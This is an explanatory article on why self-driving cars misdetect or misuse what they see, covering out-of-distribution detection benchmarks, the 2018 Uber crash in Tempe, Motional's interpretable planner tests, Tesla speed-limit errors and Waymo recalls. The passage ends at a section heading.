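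Another test compares the features the network computes for an input with those of the training images. Engineers record the average and spread of each feature for each label, and the test flags an input that is far from every label's average. If a feature averages 10 for bicycles with a standard deviation of 2, an object with a value of 18 is four standard deviations from the bicycle average. Mahalanobis distance, the usual measure for many features at once, also takes into account which features tend to rise and fall together.

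Engineers can also train several models separately and flag inputs on which the models disagree. If three of five models label a shopping trolley a bicycle and the other two label it a person, the disagreement is a reason for the car to be driven more cautiously. This method takes more computing than using one model, and it misses mistakes that all the models make. Alcorn and colleagues found that two networks with different designs and training images tended to fail on the same views of an object, so shared mistakes may be common.

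Researchers usually test these methods pixel by pixel on road scenes. They set the threshold so that the method flags 95% of the pixels on unfamiliar objects, then measure the percentage of ordinary pixels it also flags. The table gives this false-alarm rate on two parts of the Fishyscapes benchmark, as reported in *OoDDINO* (2025), which introduced the last method.

| Method | Objects pasted into street scenes | Real objects photographed on roads |
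|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold (2017) | 23.31% | 10.36% |
| Feature distance (2018) | 11.70% | 11.24% |
| RPL (2023) | 0.85% | 2.52% |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 0.27% | 0.06% |

Feature distance halved the false alarms for pasted objects but did slightly worse than the confidence threshold on real objects. The newer methods do far better on both. Some methods have an advantage because they train on examples of unfamiliar objects, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) marks those methods separately in its comparison.

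The rates also vary a lot between benchmarks. RoadAnomaly has 60 photographs of road scenes with objects that don't fit any of the 19 labels in Cityscapes. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists a false-alarm rate of 2.11% for OoDDINO on these photographs, 35 times its rate on the real objects in Fishyscapes. The next five methods in the ranking had rates of 4.92% to 17.74%.

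Even a false-alarm rate of 2.11% can produce many false alarms, because most of a street scene is ordinary. Suppose an unfamiliar object covers 1% of an image with 2 million pixels. A method that flags 95% of the object's pixels and 2.11% of the rest flags 19,000 pixels correctly and about 42,000 wrongly, so only 31% of the flagged pixels are on the object. With the confidence threshold's false-alarm rate of 23.31%, that share would be 4%.

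Whether these false alarms affect a car's driving depends on where they are in the image. Scattered pixels along the edges of buildings are easy to ignore, but 42,000 pixels together would form a square patch about 205 pixels on each side, and a patch like that on the road ahead might make the car brake unnecessarily. A rate per pixel doesn't show how often this would happen in an hour of driving.

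These benchmarks also leave out the errors in the bicycle example. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, notes that one benchmark removes images whose unexpected object is a bicycle or a child, presumably because models already have labels for them. A detector that labelled a bicycle as a stop sign would be confusing two objects it has labels for, so a test for objects without labels might not flag the error.

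### Why lookalikes are harder to flag

An unfamiliar object is easiest to flag when it looks nothing like the training images. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and showed it other small grey images. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of real digits passed, then measured how many of the other images passed. They also trained a second version to give low confidence to random noise, including noise altered to raise the classifier's confidence.

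| Images | Average confidence, ordinary training | Passed, ordinary training | Passed, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.82 | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Clothing | 0.65 | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Photographs | 0.49 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The noise training removed nearly all the errors on clothing but barely helped with letters. Some of the errors on letters are unavoidable because a handwritten letter O can be identical to a zero. Many other letters contain the same strokes and loops as digits, so they produce similar features.

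A sign classifier may be able to separate direction signs from the other labels using only a blue background, a rectangular shape and white text. A decorative board with those three features then gets a high "direction" score and lies close to the average direction sign in feature space. Several models trained on the same images would probably give it the same wrong label.

Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't solve this. In the same test video, the classifier labelled two real directional boards with unfamiliar layouts as "direction", with confidences of only 0.50 and 0.52. Any threshold high enough to reject the decorative board at 0.89 would also reject both real ones. To tell signs from decorations, the classifier would need a feature that differs between them, such as the meaning of the text, and training images that make this feature useful.

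### Missed objects have no confidence score

All these tests apply only to objects the detector reports. When it misses a sign, it produces no box, label or confidence for it, so a system that checks only reported objects can't detect the error. Mishra and colleagues attribute most of their system's errors on unlit rural roads to the detection stage, before the classifier had produced any score.

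A detector may miss an object because its box scored just below the threshold, and lowering the threshold would then recover it. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, tested this on Belgian road signs. At a threshold of 0.5, their detector missed 25% of the signs in normal images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To bring the miss rate back to 25% in rain or fog, they would have had to accept every box the detector proposed, however low its score.

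The researchers built an alarm that uses the detector's features to detect missed signs. It finds areas where the features respond strongly but the detector has reported nothing. A second, smaller network then classifies each area as a missed sign or a harmless response. The researchers trained this network on areas from images where they knew the position of every sign.

With the alarm set to catch 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its warnings were correct, both on the Belgian images and on German ones that neither network had trained on. On the Belgian images, the figure was 89% in simulated rain and 77% in simulated fog. For a separate image classifier that re-examined the detector's rejected boxes, it was 49% in normal conditions.

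For 1,000 signs in normal conditions, the detector would miss 250. The alarm would catch 200 of these, leaving 50 unnoticed, and would raise about 22 false warnings. In fog, the detector would miss 600. The alarm would catch 480 of these, leaving 120 unnoticed, and would raise about 147 false warnings.

These are best-case numbers, because the 80% covers only missed signs that still produced a strong response in the detector's features. Rahman and colleagues observe that most missed signs do, but when one doesn't, the alarm has nothing to classify. Both the detector and the alarm would miss a sign hidden by thick fog, or one so unusual that none of the detector's features respond to it.

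## What went wrong when self-driving cars met people with bicycles?

In two well-documented cases, a self-driving car detected a person with a bicycle in time to stop, but its path-planning software made poor use of the detection. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. In tests by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the automated taxi developer Motional, a car stopped for a cyclist only because a backup system overrode its planner.

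To avoid a cyclist, a self-driving car has to detect an object and measure its position, classify it, and choose a path that takes it into account. The car can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another.

### Labels and predicted paths in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of the software's labels and forecasts, timed to a tenth of a second. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 45 miles an hour in the right-hand lane of a dry, street-lit road at night. Herzberg was walking across the road from the left, at a spot with no crosswalk.

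The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary |
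| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors worked well. Radar detected Herzberg when the SUV was about 107 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software then tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

The log lists radar as the source of the first label and lidar as the source of all the later ones, although the software also used camera images for classification. The crash is therefore weak evidence about the image classifiers and detectors described so far, but much better evidence of how a wrong label affects the rest of the car's software.

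The software predicted most objects' paths from their earlier positions and a goal typical of their label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary, so it counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the SUV's path.

A change of label also erased the object's history. To estimate a velocity, software needs at least two positions:

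velocity = change in position ÷ time between the measurements

When the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. With only one position left, it could not calculate a velocity, so its forecast became "stationary" at 4.2 seconds and again at 2.6 seconds, even though the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" normally implied movement.

The lost positions would have been enough to show that Herzberg was crossing the road. Assuming she walked at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved about 2.4 metres to the right between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which is 4.1 metres wide. Continuing her path in a straight line for another 3.9 seconds would put her 5.5 metres further right, more than a metre inside the SUV's lane.

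At that moment the SUV was 74 metres from the point of impact. With a correct forecast, it could have stopped within that distance by braking steadily at about 2.7 metres per second squared, well below the software's limit of 7.

Even keeping the history might not have been enough. The software labelled Herzberg a "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in that time, yet the software continued to forecast a path along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the expected goal of a bicycle than to the sideways movement. The label was also partly right, because Herzberg was pushing a bicycle.

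The "pedestrian" label would not have guaranteed a correct forecast either. The software gave pedestrians near a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but gave no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still forecast that someone would cross if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian and measured their velocity. If the correct label had first appeared 1.5 seconds before impact, the software would have had no history from which to calculate that velocity.

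The NTSB gives slightly different accounts of why the correct label never appeared. In one passage, it blames the lack of a crosswalk and a system that wasn't designed to account for people crossing elsewhere. In its analysis, it treats the label and the goal as separate limitations, and notes that identifying objects is difficult for any automated system. It doesn't explain in either passage which measurements made Herzberg resemble a vehicle, so the cause of the original recognition error is unclear.

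Designers can allow for people who get off their bicycles. Guidance from the self-driving company Argo AI, reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, lists walking a bicycle among the behaviours a system should expect from a cyclist, and recommends forecasting several possible paths. Uber's software also generated several possible paths for each object, but doing so helps only if one of them resembles what the person does.

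### The last 1.5 seconds

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the SUV's lane. The software labelled her "other", which meant it treated her as stationary, and planned to steer around her on the right. This plan was reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Within 0.3 seconds the gap had closed and the SUV could no longer steer around her.

The software then changed the label back to "bicycle", predicted a path in the SUV's own lane, and registered an imminent collision. It had no tracking history for the newly labelled bicycle, so even this correct forecast probably relied on its usual assumption that a bicycle travels along whichever lane it is in.

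Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this second began.

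Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This is the trade-off between missed and false detections again, but the engineers applied it to the brakes instead of the detector's threshold. The delay reduced the harm from false detections at the risk of greater harm when the hazard was real.

After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. If it could not, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV had slowed from 44 miles an hour to 39 when it hit Herzberg, mostly because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction.

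A rough calculation shows that the delay left the SUV too little room to stop within the software's braking limits. From the recorded speeds, the SUV covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, but stopping from 43 miles an hour takes about 27 metres even at the full 7 metres per second squared. The actual stopping distance would have been longer, because the software also limited how fast braking could build up, and reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds.

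| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits at the time | 35 mph |
| Immediate braking with the faster build-up Uber allowed later | 23 mph |

The last two speeds are estimates that ignore delay in the brakes themselves, and the last also assumes that the limit of 7 stayed the same. They suggest that removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference, but that also letting the braking build up faster would have reduced the speed much more. A slower impact is less likely to kill. A correct forecast a few seconds earlier would have prevented the collision without either change.

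### The operator and the company

Uber relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

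Darkness does not explain the operator's late reaction. In the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision, but the NTSB found that people at the scene could see much further than the recording suggests. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer with a bicycle on the road under the same lighting. Another officer, driving the same SUV towards her at 5 miles an hour, could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

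The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor either the road or the automated system. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to guard against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

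The NTSB left the recognition error out of its statement of probable cause and included it in a separate finding that Uber did not adequately manage the risks from its software's known limits. The NTSB expected a system under development to make errors, and judged the company by what it had done to keep those errors from hurting anyone.

This is a sensible way to judge a test programme, but it is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on the operator. The same investigation cites research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. A company that assigns this task to one person should expect some lapses, even if that person isn't using a phone.

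Uber had the information to anticipate both problems. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber included such encounters in its operators' training but did not design its software to predict them.

Uber had also removed several safeguards. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew in each car from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator now had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

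Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17 of them, braking delayed the SUV just long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the SUV hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

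These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system was also near its limit, because Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking for speeds of up to 43 miles an hour. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the simulations some independent support. Thatcham sent a dummy pushing a bicycle across the path of the same model of Volvo, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it.

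Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, and the car braked in time.

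That result comes from the company's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied, so it does not show how the software would handle a different person or road. The simulation also combined several changes, including a correct label, so it does not show whether keeping the earlier positions would have prevented the crash if the labels had still been wrong.

### A planner that ignored a cyclist

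In the classic design, engineers can read the labels and predicted paths in a log, as investigators did after the Tempe crash. A neural-network planner is harder to examine because it converts sensor data into a long list of unlabelled internal numbers, and then converts those into a path.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature*, September 2026) describes a way to name some of this information. The method, CW-Net, adds a layer to the middle of the planner. The layer turns the internal numbers into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to choose the path from those scores.

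Suppose, for example, that the last part calculated only how hard to brake, in metres per second squared:

braking = 3 × "stopped vehicle" score + 4 × "close to cyclist" score

With scores of 0.02 and 0.005, the result is 0.08, or almost no braking. If the cyclist score rose to 0.9, the result would be about 3.7. The real calculation is more complicated and produces a whole path, but there too, a concept with a score near zero contributes almost nothing to the decision.

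CW-Net displays scores that the planner used in making its decision, whereas many other methods generate an explanation afterwards that may have little to do with how the network decided. The researchers trained the layer to recognise concepts in labelled driving scenes and to reproduce the original planner's driving. Tomov, an engineer at Motional who co-wrote the study, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that driving performance differed by less than 1%.

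Kenny and colleagues tested the system in a real car on a closed course with a safety driver. In one test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to them. But the "close to cyclist" score stayed below 1%. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not using that information.

Further analysis confirmed that a separate emergency braking system, not the planner, stopped the car when it got too close. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. After seeing the low score, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

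MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* attributes the underlying fault to a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", whereas Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist properly but the planner did not base its decisions on the detection. The two descriptions are compatible if the "model" is the planner. Neither establishes whether the planner had failed to learn from examples of cyclists or whether an engineer's choice of settings had kept it from using the detection.

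In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the cause, but when the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", so the planner was braking for a vehicle that did not exist.

Removing the cone was a good test because it changed only one part of the scene. It ruled out the cone as a necessary cause, but did not identify what in the scene had raised the score. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to patterns in the planner's training data, which is plausible. To confirm this, the researchers would need to find the feature responsible and show that the car drives on without it.

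Both episodes involved an earlier, experimental planner that Tomov says had notable gaps. They show that a learned planner can fail in these ways, but not how often Motional's current cars do.

### How reliable are the concept scores?

A score can affect the car's path even if its name is misleading. Suppose the layer's "stopped vehicle" score also rises for a certain kind of shadow. If such a shadow made the car brake, the display would correctly show that this score caused the braking, but a person reading the name would look for a vehicle.

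In the 2024 preprint, precision (the share of detections that are correct) averaged only 0.23 across the concepts. It was 0.03 for stop signs, meaning about 97 of every 100 reported stop signs were wrong, and 0.00 for cyclists.

A concept can still be useful when its precision is low. If an object is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, as with the pixels flagged in street scenes. A layer with low precision could therefore still detect nearly every cyclist. A precision of zero is more serious, because it means that the layer made no correct detections, or so few that the figure rounds to zero.

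This weakens the evidence from the cyclist test. If the layer hardly ever recognises cyclists, a score below 1% is to be expected near any cyclist. The score may have been low because the planner's internal numbers contained almost no information about the cyclist, in which case the original planner would also have ignored the person. Alternatively, the numbers may have contained the information but the new layer failed to extract it. CW-Net itself would then have caused the failure, because the last part of the planner could use only the concept scores.

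The small difference in average performance does not show which explanation is right. Cyclists are rare in driving data, so a planner could get much worse at avoiding them while its average score barely changed. Researchers could check directly by giving the planner the same scene with and without the layer and comparing the two paths.

The path that the planner chose is better evidence than the score, because it would have led to a collision no matter how badly the layer recognises cyclists. It is therefore fairly certain that the planner in the car was not avoiding the cyclist, but less certain that the original planner had the same fault.

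The precision figures may also have changed since the preprint. MIT News reports that the published version used 130 million training examples, but the preprint gives sizes from 70.5 million to 423 million.

Even so, the explanations seem to have helped people predict what the car would do. MIT News reports an improvement for the safety driver and significant improvements in larger online studies, where people without special training judged scenes from Las Vegas roads. An operator who watches a car stop for a cyclist ten times will naturally trust it the eleventh. A warning that the planner is not accounting for the cyclist could correct that trust before the backup fails, if the operator is looking at the display and the score is accurate.

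### Sensing, naming and using

| | Tempe | Cyclist test | Cone test, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact | Yes | No vehicle was there |
| Named | Vehicle, other and bicycle, but never pedestrian | Detected by the perception system, but the planner's cyclist score was under 1% | "Approaching stopped vehicle" in the planner |
| Used | Wrong forecasts, and earlier positions discarded | Ignored by the planner | Planner stopped for it |
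| Result | Fatal collision | Emergency braking stopped the car | Unnecessary stop |

In Tempe, the misclassifications were harmful because of how the software used them. The object's positions alone showed that it was moving steadily towards the SUV's lane, and a planner could have slowed down for it without knowing what it was. Either a more accurate classifier or software that kept more information when the classification changed would have helped.

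In the cyclist test, the perception system detected the cyclist, but the planner did not respond to the detection. A better classifier would not have fixed this. Engineers would have to change the planner's settings, its training or both.

The failure in the cyclist test would also be easy to overlook, because the car would have passed a test that checked only the perception system's detections, or one that checked only whether the car stopped. The fault was in the path that the planner chose before the emergency brakes overrode it.

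## Why have cars misread signs, lights and obstacles?

In most documented cases, the car detected the object but its software then handled that information badly. Cars have also mistaken one object for another, but the evidence for those errors is mostly drivers' own videos. The first kind of error is better documented, largely because Waymo must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

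### The moon, a restaurant sign and a billboard

The best-known cases of cars mistaking one object for a lookalike involve Tesla's driver assistance software, now called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes but needs a human driver to supervise it. In reported cases, the car's screen showed the moon as a yellow traffic light, and the software treated a Burger King sign and a billboard as stop signs. *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Tech Keeps Getting Fooled by the Moon*, a short note from the University of Central Florida, mentions all three and links to a Business Insider article from July 2021.

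A video of the screen is good evidence that the software displayed a traffic light. But it doesn't include the detector's scores, and it can't show how often the error happens, because people don't post videos of drives where the software correctly ignores the moon. The reports are also at least five years old, and Tesla has updated its software many times since.

A car can mistake the moon for a yellow traffic light because the two can look alike to a camera. The moon is about half a degree wide, the same apparent size as a 30-centimetre traffic light lens about 33 metres away. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a camera records both as discs about 18 pixels across, and a low moon is often yellow. At night the dark housing around a real light may be barely visible, so in a single frame little would distinguish the two except their surroundings.

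Comparing several frames would easily distinguish the moon from a traffic light. When the car has driven half the distance to a real light, the lens looks twice as wide, but the moon still looks the same size. A map of traffic lights would also help.

The Burger King sign had red lettering and stood on a pole, so it shared some features with a stop sign. Nobody seems to have tested which of these features caused the error. Testing this would require changing one feature at a time, as Kenny and colleagues did when they removed the traffic cone.

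A vision system can also correctly recognise a stop sign pictured on a billboard but wrongly treat it as a traffic sign. Ben Nassi and colleagues tested this kind of error in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). They projected images of people and road signs, and inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second. A Tesla's driver-assistance system responded to such images as if they were real objects.

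This is stronger evidence than the drivers' videos because the researchers controlled what the car saw. But they chose images to fool it, as other researchers did with altered stop signs, so the tests don't show how often ordinary advertisements have the same effect. Lidar would help with only some of these images. It would measure flat road where a projected person seemed to stand, but it couldn't distinguish a real stop sign from a picture of one by shape, because both are flat. To reject the picture, the software would have to use its size, its height or the billboard around it.

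### A speed limit that the car read but did not apply

In July 2026, the Belgian group Johanna.be tested Tesla's FSD for three days over about 400 kilometres. According to *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels and averaged 44 km/h. Its screen showed that the software had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. The group reported that this happened in "nearly every 30-zone".

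A better sign classifier would not fix this, because the classifier had already read the sign correctly. The fault must be in how the software chose which limit to apply. It may have used an outdated map instead of the sign, or stopped applying the sign's limit too early. An ordinary Belgian speed limit sign applies only until the next junction, but a zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone. Software that treated both kinds alike would return to 50 km/h, the usual limit in Belgian towns outside Brussels, after the first junction. Both explanations are guesses, and the test can't distinguish between them.

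The extra speed matters because stopping distance grows faster than speed. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 23 metres from 44 km/h. The faster car would still be travelling at about 42 km/h when it reached the place where the slower one stopped, because it would have barely begun to brake.

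Johanna.be also filmed the car trying to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian rules require drivers to stay behind them. To follow this rule, the software has to detect the cyclist, recognise the sign at the start of the street and keep applying the rule until the cycle street ends.

The group campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, and three days of driving is a small test. Still, others can check some of its claims against its videos. The group also reported favourable results, finding that the car "behaved cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, often yielding proactively", though it did not think this made up for the failures.

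Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. A study it released in September claimed that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of the traffic around them. Both Tesla and Johanna.be could be right, since a car that keeps up with traffic in a 30 km/h zone may well be driving at 44 km/h.

A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD, told Reuters that the driver remains fully responsible and must be ready to intervene. But a driver who missed the roadside sign would probably check the limit shown on the screen, which was often wrong.

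### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's taxis have no driver to correct such errors. When the company finds a safety defect, it files a recall with NHTSA and usually fixes the defect by updating the software. The table lists the fault behind each recall, as described in Waymo's filings or, for the two November 2026 recalls, in press accounts.

| Filed | Vehicles | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
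| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Forecast of the pickup's motion |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Damage score and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates and chains | Detection or response |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Forecast and planning |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car did not stop for a flooded lane | Response to a detected hazard |
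| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Recognition, planning or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after an officer had stopped it | Response after losing sight of the officer |

The vehicle counts include every car with the affected software, even if it never encountered the situation that causes the fault, so they reflect the size of the fleet rather than the number of errors. The explanations of the causes come from Waymo, which knows its software best but has an interest in describing each fault as narrow and fixed.

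### A towed pickup and a utility pole

The first case resembles the forecasting errors in Tempe. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car in that lane approached from behind and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

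In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo blames an incorrect forecast of the towed pickup's motion and doesn't mention any failure to detect it. A towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this one persistently travelled off to the side. Waymo calls the arrangement exceptionally rare, which is believable, but the second collision shows a weakness of an automated fleet, because cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake that two human drivers might not both have made.

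The utility pole was a much more ordinary object. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole at low speed, damaging the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
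- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
- No other object near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the filing, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. Such a score is useful because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is also dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner calculates the cost of a path as

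cost = chance of contact × damage score

and that stopping short costs 0.05. If the path leads straight into a pole with a damage score of 1, its cost is 1 and the car stops short. If the score is 0.01, the path costs only 0.01 and the car drives on. It can therefore hit a pole that it has detected and located accurately.

The four conditions also help explain why testing had not exposed the fault. If each occurred independently in one alley out of ten, all four would occur together in only one out of 10,000. In most other alleys, the map edge or a nearby bin would have kept the car away from the pole, and the test would have looked like a success.

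*the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post about the accident, similarly guesses that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the problem. The post also asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. This criticism is fair, because engineers can find such an error before a collision by running the perception system on recordings of poles and reading the scores.

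Waymo updated both the software and the map, and either change might have prevented this collision. A corrected map keeps cars away from known poles, while corrected software should also help with poles missing from the map.

### Gates, chains and floodwater

The recall over gates and chains involved more collisions, but the stated cause is vaguer. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 injured anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection. Some may therefore have resulted from recognition errors and others from planning errors, but the report doesn't give the number of each.

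A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it is so thin. A chain 2 centimetres thick and 20 metres away is only about 2 pixels thick in the image from the camera described earlier. A box drawn around it contains mostly the road behind, so most features in the box are those of an open road. Lidar may also miss part of the chain, because beams separated by 0.1 degrees are about 3.5 centimetres apart at that distance.

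Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA began its inquiry. It reports that software it released on 7 November 2024, and had rolled out to the whole fleet by 26 December, significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The last of the nine additional collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and it is unclear from the filing whether that car had the new software.

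The floodwater case is clearer because the perception system had recognised the hazard, so the error was in the car's response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that may detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down, but not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that an empty car encountered a flooded lane on 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, which reduced the chance of a car encountering a flood while engineers worked on the software.

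### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly failed to do this. The school district in Austin, Texas, collected footage of at least 19 incidents. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) reports that in some of the videos the car slowed or stopped before driving past the bus.

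That sequence suggests that the car had recognised the bus, which fits Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way while children were still getting on or off.

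In this account, recognising the bus contributed to the error because it triggered the rule about blocking, which applied only to priority vehicles. Training the detector on more pictures of school buses would not have helped. Waymo changed the planner so that staying still for a school bus outranks getting out of the way, and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions.

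The explanation may not cover every incident. NHTSA had opened its investigation after a media report about one Waymo car. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of a school bus, passed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the car's sensors may not have detected it at first. NHTSA wrote that the car failed to stop and remain stopped, which leaves the cause open, and asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses.

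Incidents continued after the update. Austin's school police gave Waymo a video from 1 December 2025 of one of its cars passing a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

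The later violations make the original explanation look incomplete. The update may have fixed the rule about priority vehicles but left another fault, or it may have fixed the rule only in some situations. NHTSA's new inquiry is meant to find the causes of the later violations.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

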